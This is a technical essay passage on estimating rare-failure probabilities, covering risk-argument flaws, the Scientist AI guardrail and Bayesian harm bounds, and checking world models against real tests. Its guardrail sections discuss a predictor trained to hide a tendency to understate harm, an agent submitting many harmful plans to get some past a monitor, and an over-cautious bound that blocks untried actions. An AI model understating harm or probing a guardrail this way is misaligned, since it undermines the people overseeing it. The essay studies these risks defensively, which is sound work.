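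A flaw may lie in the background theory, the model or the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction of lithium-7. To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Retractions are a crude guide to errors in risk calculations, though, since many flaws don't lead to retraction and many that do would not change a safety conclusion.

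Ord and colleagues argue that a one-in-a-billion probability can rise a great deal but can barely fall, so the chance that a flaw has overstated the risk does not offset the chance that it has understated it. Even if their own correction has only a 10 percent chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

The weak point is $P(X\mid\text{not }S)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest term to estimate and say we have very little idea what value to give it. In the running example, suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds more than the simulator's own figure only if the probability of failure given a flaw is above $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. If the flaw is a standard deviation that is 5 percent too low, the failure probability rises only to $9.6 \times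 10^{-7}$, which adds just $9.6 \times 10^{-10}$ when multiplied by one in a thousand.

*Advancing Certainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the chance of being wrong needs reasons like any other probability, and that a general reminder that science has been wrong before is not enough, because scientists learn from past mistakes. A commenter adds that if we miscalculate the odds of a lottery, we fall back on what we knew about lotteries before the calculation, so winning does not become likely. Commenters on a related essay, *confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, make much the same point about fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

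The history of those fears supports both sides. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from one feared process below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. But their corrected bound on the risk from accelerators was lower, at $10^{-12}$ per year. The original argument had a flaw, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but correcting it did not reveal a greater danger.

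The objections show that the floor varies from problem to problem. They don't justify a figure like the probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, which *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes to a physicist. Defending that figure would require showing that disaster is almost impossible even if the argument behind the figure is flawed. Independent arguments can help, because the danger remains only if all of them fail.

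Uncertain inputs are no reason to leave the term out, because omitting it sets it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers must often work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

### One number or a range?

A decision that depends only on expected losses needs only the failure probability averaged over everything uncertain, which is $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ in the running example with an uncertain standard deviation. In *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, Jyrkama and Pandey argue that nested simulation of pipes in nuclear plants shows how sensitive the failure probability is to the parameters, not how much confidence to place in the overall figure. They are right that once the analyst has chosen a distribution for the parameters, the average is a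 fixed number and only sampling error remains, but the model error is then in the choice of distribution.

The average also doesn't show that an unknown parameter affects every use of a system at once. With a million uses a day, the average implies about one failure every two days, but the 95 percent range runs from about one failure every two months to between two and three a day. Failures on different days are therefore not independent from the analyst's point of view, which matters when planning for a bad outcome.

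Averaging over uncertainty can even make a system look safer because less is known about it. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the statistics behind this problem, introduces the problem with the example of two satellites that may collide. Suppose the best estimate is that the satellites will meet exactly, and they collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other. If the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of 10 metres in each of two directions, the collision probability is 39 percent. If the standard deviation is a kilometre, the probability falls to 0.005 percent, even though the poorer tracking data have not made the satellites any safer.

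*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* recommends describing a failure probability by a set of values or a Bayesian distribution, instead of one exact number, when knowledge is incomplete. A range is most useful when the analyst states which uncertainties it includes. Suppose a regulator allows a failure probability of one in a million. The running example's average of $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ is below that limit, but there is a 15 percent chance that the true standard deviation puts the probability above it. If the analyst took 1,800 more measurements and the estimated standard deviation stayed at 1, that chance would fall to about one in 2,000. The worst case of $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ would still be over the limit. The analyst should report it separately because it depends on how far the simulator's structure might be wrong, which those measurements would hardly test.

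## Can a world model's harm estimates be checked by its own simulations?

A learned world model can generate rollouts, so the methods described so far can run inside it. Suppose the model estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that an action causes a disaster. An obvious test is to simulate the action in the same model, using splitting or importance sampling to reach the rare outcomes, and compare the two estimates. What a match would prove depends on how the model produced the first estimate.

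### How Scientist AI estimates harm

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, is now developing Scientist AI, the proposed guardrail described in the first section. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. In the original 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, a world model generates theories, each a set of causes and effects that could explain the data. A neural network called the *inference machine* then answers questions by combining the theories.

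Each theory $\tau$ gets a weight from Bayes' rule, given the data $D$:

$$P(\tau\mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau).$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The likelihood $P(D\mid\tau)$ rewards theories that fit the data. The probability that an action $x$ causes harm $H$ is then a weighted average:

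$$P(H\mid x,D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau).$$

Averaging over explanations that fit the data protects against overconfidence. Ordinary training can put all its weight on one of several explanations that fit equally well, and the action may happen to be harmless under that one. The average also covers different readings of the safety rule, since people rarely define harm precisely.

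Nobody can compute this sum over all possible theories, so the inference machine approximates it. In principle, the machine can learn entirely from data that the world model simulates. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network.

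The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues still averages over several answers but computes the average differently. A single Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use a second network, the Explainer, which generates a few unobserved facts relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely these facts are, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over several such sets. This is a Monte Carlo calculation, but every probability in it comes from the Predictor.

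### Why agreement is not evidence about the world

Let $q$ be the harm probability that the system states, $p_M$ the one that its world model implies, and $p_{\text{true}}$ the real one. The error in $q$ splits in two, as in the previous section:

$$q - p_{\text{true}} = (q - p_M) + (p_M - p_{\text{true}}).$$

A sound rare-event estimator run inside the world model converges to $p_M$, so comparing its result with $q$ measures the gap $q - p_M$. The comparison doesn't depend on the other gap, $p_M - p_{\text{true}}$, so it can't be used to check whether the world model is accurate.

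If a predictor assumed a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.05, like the analyst in the previous section, its estimate of the failure probability would be 3.3 times too low. Running more simulations under the same assumption would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong.

If an inference machine learned from the world model's simulations, agreement between its stated probability and the world model's rollouts mainly shows that the training worked. If the world model leaves out a hazard, that hazard is missing from the training data, the stated probability and the rollouts used to check it.

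More computing does not make a world model's simulations an independent check on its harm estimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio counts it as good news that the estimates can converge to the true posterior with more computing and no more data. This helps the calculation, but the posterior is only what the prior and the existing data imply. The 2026 safety case states that its theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

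### What a coherence check can find

The gap between $q$ and $p_M$ can still be dangerous, and simulation is a good way to find it. Suppose a predictor puts the chance that an action hurts someone at one in a billion. It also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the action jams a valve, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a jammed valve hurts someone. The last two figures imply a risk of at least one in a million, so we can tell without outside data that at least one of the three figures is wrong.

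The 2026 safety case relies partly on such constraints. Training would penalise a predictor with a hidden tendency to understate harm unless it kept its intermediate probabilities consistent with the false conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might also have beliefs that it cannot express as statements, and the check could miss these.

Estimates can be consistent with each other and all be wrong. If the predictor's estimate of the overall risk had been one in a million, its three figures would be consistent. But if the valve actually jams one time in ten, the risk is at least 100 times higher than that estimate.

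Coherence checks matter most when another AI chooses the actions. If the inference machine wrongly clears one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans will get about ten through. If the world model represents the danger, a fresh simulation of every plan about to be approved could catch most of them.

The predictor can help with this check. The ideal score for splitting is the probability that a half-finished rollout will end in harm, and the predictor's harm estimate approximates that probability. With fixed levels, a bad estimate would not bias the result, but the check could still miss a danger. If the predictor gives low scores to one route to harm, splitting will make few copies of the runs on that route, as in the test with two queues, and a typical check will miss the route too. Running part of the check with a score from another source reduces this risk.

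The harmful rollouts show which chains of events lead to harm according to the model, and engineers can investigate those chains even if they distrust the probabilities. However, the rollouts include only dangers that the model already implies.

### Monte Carlo as a check on Bayesian inference

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a Bayesian inference is easier to verify than to create. A neural network could propose the inference, and conventional software could check it by Monte Carlo integration. Repeating the integration with different changes of variable would make it more efficient and cross-check the result, much like running importance sampling with several proposals.

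This covers the step from the theories and their weights to the answer, but not whether the right theories are on the list, the prior is sensible, or the data are representative. Worden accepts that any proof of safety still depends on a world model. He would not build that model from neural networks, because nobody can prove general properties of such a network. He also thinks the model must include human society, which scientific theories predict poorly.

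Even for the part it covers, Monte Carlo is a weaker check than mathematical proof checking, to which Worden compares it. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, while a Monte Carlo integral has an error. Worden says this error shrinks predictably with more samples, but that is true only once the samples reach every region that matters. In the two-sided example, repeated calculations gave the same answer, which was half the correct value. The 2025 proposal cites a similar problem as a reason to use neural networks instead of Markov chains, which can be slow and inaccurate when good theories form separate clusters. Worden's only worked example, a program for the area of a circle, involves no probabilities.

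### Theories can be rare too

Suppose the posterior gives 99 percent of its weight to a theory in which an action causes harm once in a million times, and 1 percent to a theory in which it causes harm 10 percent of the time. The average is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001.$$

Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the theory that is probably false.

If the system samples 50 theories from the posterior and averages their predictions, the chance that all 50 are the first theory is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent. In that case the estimate is one in a million, a thousand times too low, and the apparent error is zero because the 50 predictions are identical. Simulating the action more often within each theory would not help. The system would need to sample about 300 theories for a 95 percent chance of including the second one at least once, and about 10,000 for a relative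 error of 10 percent.

This is a rare-event problem in which the rare thing is a theory, so importance sampling works here too. If the system draws each of the two theories half the time, a draw of the second gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and a draw of the first gets a weight of 1.98. With 50 draws, the relative error falls from about 140 percent to 14 percent. The perfect proposal would draw theories in proportion to

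$$P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau),$$

which here means choosing the second theory 99.9 percent of the time.

The method works only if the system can generate the second theory and give it roughly the right weight. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to searching for mountains blind, with only an altimeter. Experience with other mountains helps, but the searcher can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every point on the map. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as a start. That would keep it from overlooking a danger that scientists have already described, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

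### The most cautious plausible theory

The true risk can be higher than the average, even if the average is exact. A guardrail that blocks actions with a harm probability above 1 percent would allow the action in the example, because its average is 0.1 percent. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 10 percent each time the agent takes the action.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. The majority could outvote the correct member. Acting on the highest harm probability that any member gives is safe, but one member with an absurd theory could then block every action, so the bound has to account for how plausible each theory is.

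The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, and after enough observations, the theory with the largest value of $P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau)$ gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. In the example, this product is about $10^{-6}$ for the first theory and $10^{-3}$ for the second, so the bound is the second theory's harm probability of 10 percent, and the guardrail blocks the action.

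The perfect proposal is also proportional to this product. The cautious theory is the peak of that proposal, like the design point in structural engineering. Finding it requires a separate search for each action, and a poor search can return the wrong peak. The theorem also does not specify how many observations are enough.

The other result drops the assumption of independent data, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories that remain. If

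$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory, the bound holds at all times and for all actions with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of this reciprocal never increases, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. This bound is more than $\alpha$, so the true theory stays on the list.

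### The price of an open mind

For 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the true theory has a prior weight of 20 percent, $\alpha$ must be below 1 percent, and the dangerous theory in the example barely stays on the list. But a prior that covers many theories gives each of them very little weight. Under the description-length prior, a theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior weight of roughly $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Even for a true theory this short, $\alpha$ must be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$.

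With such a small $\alpha$, a theory can set the bound even if no evidence supports the harm it predicts. For example, an altered theory could match the true one except that it predicts certain catastrophe from one action nobody has tried. If this exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, the altered theory starts with about a millionth of the true theory's weight. Both theories predict the same data until someone tries the action, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change before then. A millionth is far above $\alpha$, so the altered theory stays on the list and the bound for that action is 100 percent.

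The 2024 paper lists this overcaution first among its open problems and suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. That would help more with actions the mentor has shown than with new ones.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward. Each reward varies randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 1. An episode ends after 25 turns, or earlier if a reward exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. The player prefers arms that seem to give high rewards, so seeking reward conflicts with safety.

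There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a theory with the same prior weight, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails. One used the average over theories, two used the bounds, and one used the true theory, which the others were not given.

The performance of the guardrail using the bound that does not assume independent data depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound that assumes independent data was also very conservative, and its assumption did not hold for these data.

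Since each theory has a prior weight of $1/1{,}024$, the theorem gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. At larger values, the bound still exceeded the true harm probability more often than the theorem required. But for actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. Less dangerous actions accounted for the good overall record, so the share of all estimates that exceed the true probability is a poor measure of a guardrail.

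Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with a risk of up to 10 percent. If every action in a 25-turn episode carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion would be 93 percent.

The experiment shows how the bounds trade reward for safety when their central condition holds. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, the posterior was exact, and harm was fairly common. The experiment does not test what happens when the true theory is missing or when the harm is a one-in-a-million event.

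### Does the bound assume what it should show?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay from July 2026, mainly objects that the true theory may be missing from the system's theories. Both bounds require the true theory to have non-zero prior weight, a condition called *realizability*. The essay argues that verifying this condition would require showing that one of the system's theories describes the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. That is the same problem as showing that the world model is adequate, which a safety guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against text written with the help of language models, so the essay has little authority, but readers can check its argument against the papers.

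The objection is logically too strong. Having the true theory somewhere on a list is a much weaker condition than knowing which theory is true, and a long enough list may meet it without any inspection. Bengio and colleagues give essentially this answer in their 2026 safety case, written before the essay appeared. They allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should be able to express every known scientific model.

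The objection is stronger in practice. A broader list gives the true theory a smaller prior weight and forces the bound to allow for more unfounded predictions of harm. A computer can also examine only a tiny part of such a list. If the search never finds a theory, the effect on a guardrail is the same as if that theory were not on the list, even if it has positive prior weight.

The essay also says that no approximately correct fallback exists if the true theory is missing. The 2024 paper does mention one for independent data, where the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the worst-case calculation in the previous section showed that a model within 0.001 of the truth by this measure can still understate the probability of a rare failure by a factor of 640.

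Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. In their 2024 paper, they hope for bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, rather than a single theory that describes everything correctly. They also leave open how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability, and how to correct for the errors of a neural network that only approximates the posterior.

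### The limits of the 2026 safety case

The 2026 safety case addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Its theorem says that the probability of this is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into groups with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can increase that share. They argue that both should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards such coordination.

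They imagine a chatbot that must get past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users to cause a certain harm. If 1 percent of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share could be much larger. If one predictor in a million had a single misconception that caused all the errors, the share would be at least one in a million.

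Neither factor can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching a group of predictors for dangerous ones, and mention methods from statistical physics that sample systems at different energy levels. This would apply rare-event simulation to predictors instead of events. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

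The safety case does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing. It also assumes, without proof, that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk acceptable over a whole deployment. Approving each answer separately does not ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1 percent, and the effects compounded, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000.

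## What outside evidence can support a simulator's estimates of rare failures?

A world model's simulations cannot reveal a hazard that the model leaves out, so checking its accuracy requires observations of the real system. These observations will hardly ever include the rare failure itself, but they can include the more common events that lead up to it.

### Checking the early levels

Suppose a simulator reaches a one-in-a-million failure through six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. An engineer can run 10,000 real trials, count how many pass each level, and compare the counts with the simulator's predictions. The table shows this comparison for the running example, with the failure threshold lowered from 5 to 4.75 so that the probability is one in a million. The last column shows the expected counts if the input's real standard deviation is 1.05 instead of 1.

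| Level | Score exceeds | Expected count if the simulator is right | Relative error of the measured factor | Expected count if the standard deviation is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1,000 | 3% | 1,111 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 100 | 9% | 134 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10 | 30% | 16 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1 | 95% | 2 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | over 100% | 0.24 |
| Failure | 4.75 | 0.01 | over 100% | 0.03 |

The trials can check the first three factors, whose product is one in a thousand. The only evidence for the remaining factor, also one in a thousand, is the simulator.

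The wrong standard deviation makes failure three times as likely. This error is easiest to detect at the lowest level, where the count of 1,111 is nearly four standard deviations above the predicted 1,000. At level 3, a count of 16 instead of 10 could be chance. Common events therefore provide a sensitive test for errors that affect the whole distribution, but little evidence about errors confined to the tail.

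*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) gives an example from the power grid of Surabaya, Indonesia. Eleven local supply lines were each unavailable on about 2 percent of days. A normal distribution of daily load can match those records, and so can a simulator in which heat and storms sometimes push the load much higher. If planners use the normal distribution to size the lines for one outage day in ten years, the simulator predicts three to seven times as many outages. The simulator's tail is assumed rather than measured, so the example shows only how much two models that fit the same record can differ.

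In principle, real trials can also start partway to failure, as when a track test begins with the car already in a near-miss. Running 1,000 such tests at each level would measure each factor of 0.1 to within about 10 percent. But the starting situations must resemble those in which the car really reaches that level. Almost no real cases exist beyond level 3, so the engineer would have to take the starting situations from the simulator.

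### When near-misses mislead

A near-miss is useful as a level only if failures usually pass through it. If hard braking counts as a near-miss, a car that never detects a pedestrian can hit one without having a near-miss. Suppose such missed detections cause a crash once in 100,000 trials, and the simulator, which omits them, estimates the probability of any crash at one in a million. If that estimate is right for all other crashes, the true probability is 11 times the estimate. The missed detections add nothing to the counts at the early levels, and 10,000 trials have only about a 10 percent chance of producing even one such crash.

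Defining near-misses by distance avoids this problem, since every collision begins with two objects getting close. But some close passes are far more dangerous than others. Suppose that per million trips, a fleet has 1,000 close passes in slow traffic, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming a crash, and ten at junctions, each with a one-in-ten chance. If a software update halves the close passes in slow traffic and doubles those at junctions, near-misses fall from 1,010 to 520, but expected crashes rise from about one to two.

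Counting near-misses separately by cause would reveal this change. But to decide which causes to separate, analysts must know how likely each is to lead to a crash, and for the rarest causes that knowledge again comes mostly from the simulator.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real tests

Real tests can also correct a simulator's average directly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use control variates, which appeared earlier as a way to improve importance sampling. Let $F_i$ be the result of real test $i$ and $G_i$ the simulated result for the same situation. There are $n$ such pairs and $k$ further simulated results $G'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

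$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i + \beta\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n G_i\right).$$

If the $n$ paired situations happened to be easier than usual in simulation, they were probably easier in reality too, and the bracketed term corrects for that. The simulator can be biased without biasing the estimate, because a constant error appears in both of the simulator's averages and cancels. For a fixed $\beta$, the estimate is unbiased as long as all the situations come from the same distribution.

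With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.1 removes only 1 percent.

Luo and colleagues tested this on real drives through intersections, estimating the average distance to the nearest other vehicle. They had 138 real drives with simulated counterparts and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The same method can combine a simulator that needs little compute with one that needs more, an approach called *multi-fidelity* estimation. In one such test, 350 runs of the more demanding simulator, combined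 with runs of the other, were as good as 715 runs of the more demanding one alone.

The method reduced the variance by only 0.3 percent for a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07. A learned function that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But fitting it used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the net reduction in variance was only 6 percent.

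These tests all estimated averages, and Luo and colleagues leave tail risks to future work. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, Iyanda and Arief derive a simple approximation:

$$\rho^2 \approx \text{recall} \times \text{precision}.$$

Here *recall* is the share of cases failing in reality that also fail in simulation, and *precision* is the share of cases failing in simulation that also fail in reality. The formula was derived for a classifier that predicts the outcome of an expensive simulation, but it holds for any two yes-or-no results.

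Even a very good simulator leaves too many real tests to run. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10 percent takes about 100 million real tests without a simulator. If the simulator predicts real failures with 90 percent recall and 90 percent precision, the squared correlation between simulated and real outcomes, $\rho^2$, is 0.81, and 19 million real tests are still needed even with unlimited simulation.

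If no real test fails, the method adds no information about the size of $p$. Analysts usually choose $\beta$ from the observed covariance between real and simulated results, which is zero when every $F_i$ is zero, so the estimate is zero too. If the analyst instead fixes $\beta$ at 1 and none of the paired simulations fails either, the formula returns the simulator's own failure rate. Iyanda and Arief found in their experiments that the correction could increase the variance when there were only about two failures, and they recommend waiting for about twenty.

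A high correlation in ordinary tests doesn't guarantee a high one for failures. Iyanda and Arief consider a stand-in for the load on a power line. The stand-in and the actual load are both normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.98. Using the stand-in to predict overloads removes 54 percent of the variance when overloads have a probability of one in a thousand and 38 percent at one in a million. A stand-in with a correlation of 0.61 removes less than 0.2 percent even at one in a thousand. The near-perfect correlation for distances at intersections therefore doesn't show that the simulator predicts which drives end in a crash.

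Simulations can still help choose which real tests to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies control variates to groups of similar situations, using a cheaper stand-in system to predict where the real one is likely to fail. This helps find failures, but the tests chosen this way are not a fair sample for estimating how often failures occur.

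### A ladder of evidence for world models

Engineers can check each part of a classical simulator against physics, but a world model learns from recordings, which mostly show actions that people or existing systems chose. Human drivers rarely steer towards a barrier, for example, so a model trained on their driving has little basis for predicting what happens when a faulty driving program steers towards one.

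Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for deciding when a world model's results should count in a safety argument. A model must meet the requirements of each level before moving to the next:

| Level | Requirement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The generated video looks realistic and stable | No conclusion about the system under test |
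| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | The model responds to actions, though perhaps wrongly |
| L2: envelope-declared | Developers state the conditions and rollout length for which the model matches reality, and the model detects and refuses other cases | Results within those limits |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the world model or the system under test caused a failure at or beyond the limits | Diagnosis of such failures, but not results outside the limits |
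| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, results in the model correlate with real results | Use as evidence of safety |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Vista produced more realistic video on both standard measures they used, but followed actions less accurately. It carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33 percent of rollouts, compared with 54 percent for Epona. The rate expected by chance was 12.5 percent. Vista's average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane width for 1.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for Epona.

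The comparison suggests that realistic video is not enough evidence that a model follows actions. Two models are too few to estimate how often video quality and action-following diverge. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the Vista rollouts came from an earlier benchmark and the Epona rollouts from a newly written adapter. Neither model was tested beyond part of L2, and that part compared rollouts with commands, not with real driving.

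L4 is also too weak a standard for rare failures. If a world model estimated every system's failure rate at half its true value, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the real rates. A correlation based on common failures would also provide little evidence about failures with a probability of one in a million.

### Comparisons with real robots

Most comparisons between world models and real robots test whether the model correctly ranks *policies*, the programs that control the robot. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies in a video world model and found a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real trials. Another AI model scored each simulated run from 0 to 5 for progress, so the correlation measures agreement on average progress, not on the probability of failure.

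Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) drew on more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies correctly on ordinary tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low. In *PolaRiS* (2025), by contrast, an open world model called Ctrl-World clearly misranked policies in varied scenes, partly because it generated false events when the robot touched objects.

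Other world models err in the more dangerous direction, making tasks easier than they are in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this bias in both models it tested. *GroundedDream* (2026) found the same bias relative to a conventional simulator, and it was largest for the weakest policies. One reason is that world models learn mainly from successful demonstrations.

The closest match in success rates comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose predictions differed from the real rates by 2.41 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to choose between policies that succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time, but an error of that size is about 24,000 times a failure probability of one in a million. The number of real trials also limits what this evidence can support. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 based on 20 real trials per policy,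 but by the rule of three, 20 trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 15 percent.

Testing whether a model correctly predicts particular failures is more informative. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions and ran them in a simulator to see which ones failed. A world model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80 percent of 484 such failures, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. Adding failures to the training data lowered this share to 38 percent on average over four training runs. On a physical arm, the share of failures predicted to look like successes fell from 90 percent to 33 percent in one training run and 40 percent in another.

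The improvement came with more false alarms. In the simulated tests, the share of successful actions that one retrained model marked as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent. When real failures are rare, false alarms at close to that rate would make up most of the estimated failure rate, as they would with an unreliable judge of language model answers.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved, turned or resized objects in a simulator until a policy's success rate dropped, then repeated the changes in seven world models. In one of the two test environments, 95.2 percent of the world models' responses understated the drop. A world model that places the boundary between success and failure too far out will understate the failure probability, however well it ranks policies on ordinary tasks.

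World models can still help find real hazards. In the Veo study, one simulated robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand, and another closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The researchers then reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props. Finding failures in simulation (falsification) and confirming them on a real robot doesn't require the model's probabilities to be right.

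### Leaving out the extremes

Developers can test whether a model can predict events more extreme than any it has seen by leaving the most extreme events out of its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split into training and test sets isn't enough, because both sets may contain equally extreme storms. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. The model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the highest class, and the researchers concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms.

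Iyanda and Arief's grid experiments show a similar effect. They trained a classifier on 10,000 ordinary simulated days and used its predictions as a control variate. The control variate removed 34 percent of the variance for outages with a probability of one in a thousand, 5 percent at one in 10,000, and none for rarer outages. When they trained the same kind of classifier on 10,000 days chosen to be hot and busy, it removed at least 60 percent at every probability level down to one in a million. The classifier is made up of decision trees, which predict a constant value beyond their training data, so other kinds of model might do better.

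Good forecasts of severe storms are evidence that a model can extrapolate only if its training data contained no similar storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two used in operational forecasting outperformed a leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. But none of the models was trained with the strongest storms left out, so these results do not show that the models can extrapolate.

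A weather model can also produce extremes that nobody has observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until the simulated storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They note that the method does not show how likely such a storm is.

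Withholding extreme observations from a model can test its predictions only for events rare enough to be withheld but common enough to appear in the record. With 10,000 real observations, a developer can withhold the ten most extreme and check whether the model predicts how often such extremes occur. Success would be some reason to trust the model's estimates for rarer events, but a one-in-a-million event is 100 times rarer than the rarest event likely to be in the record.

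### Using a learned model to guide a physical one

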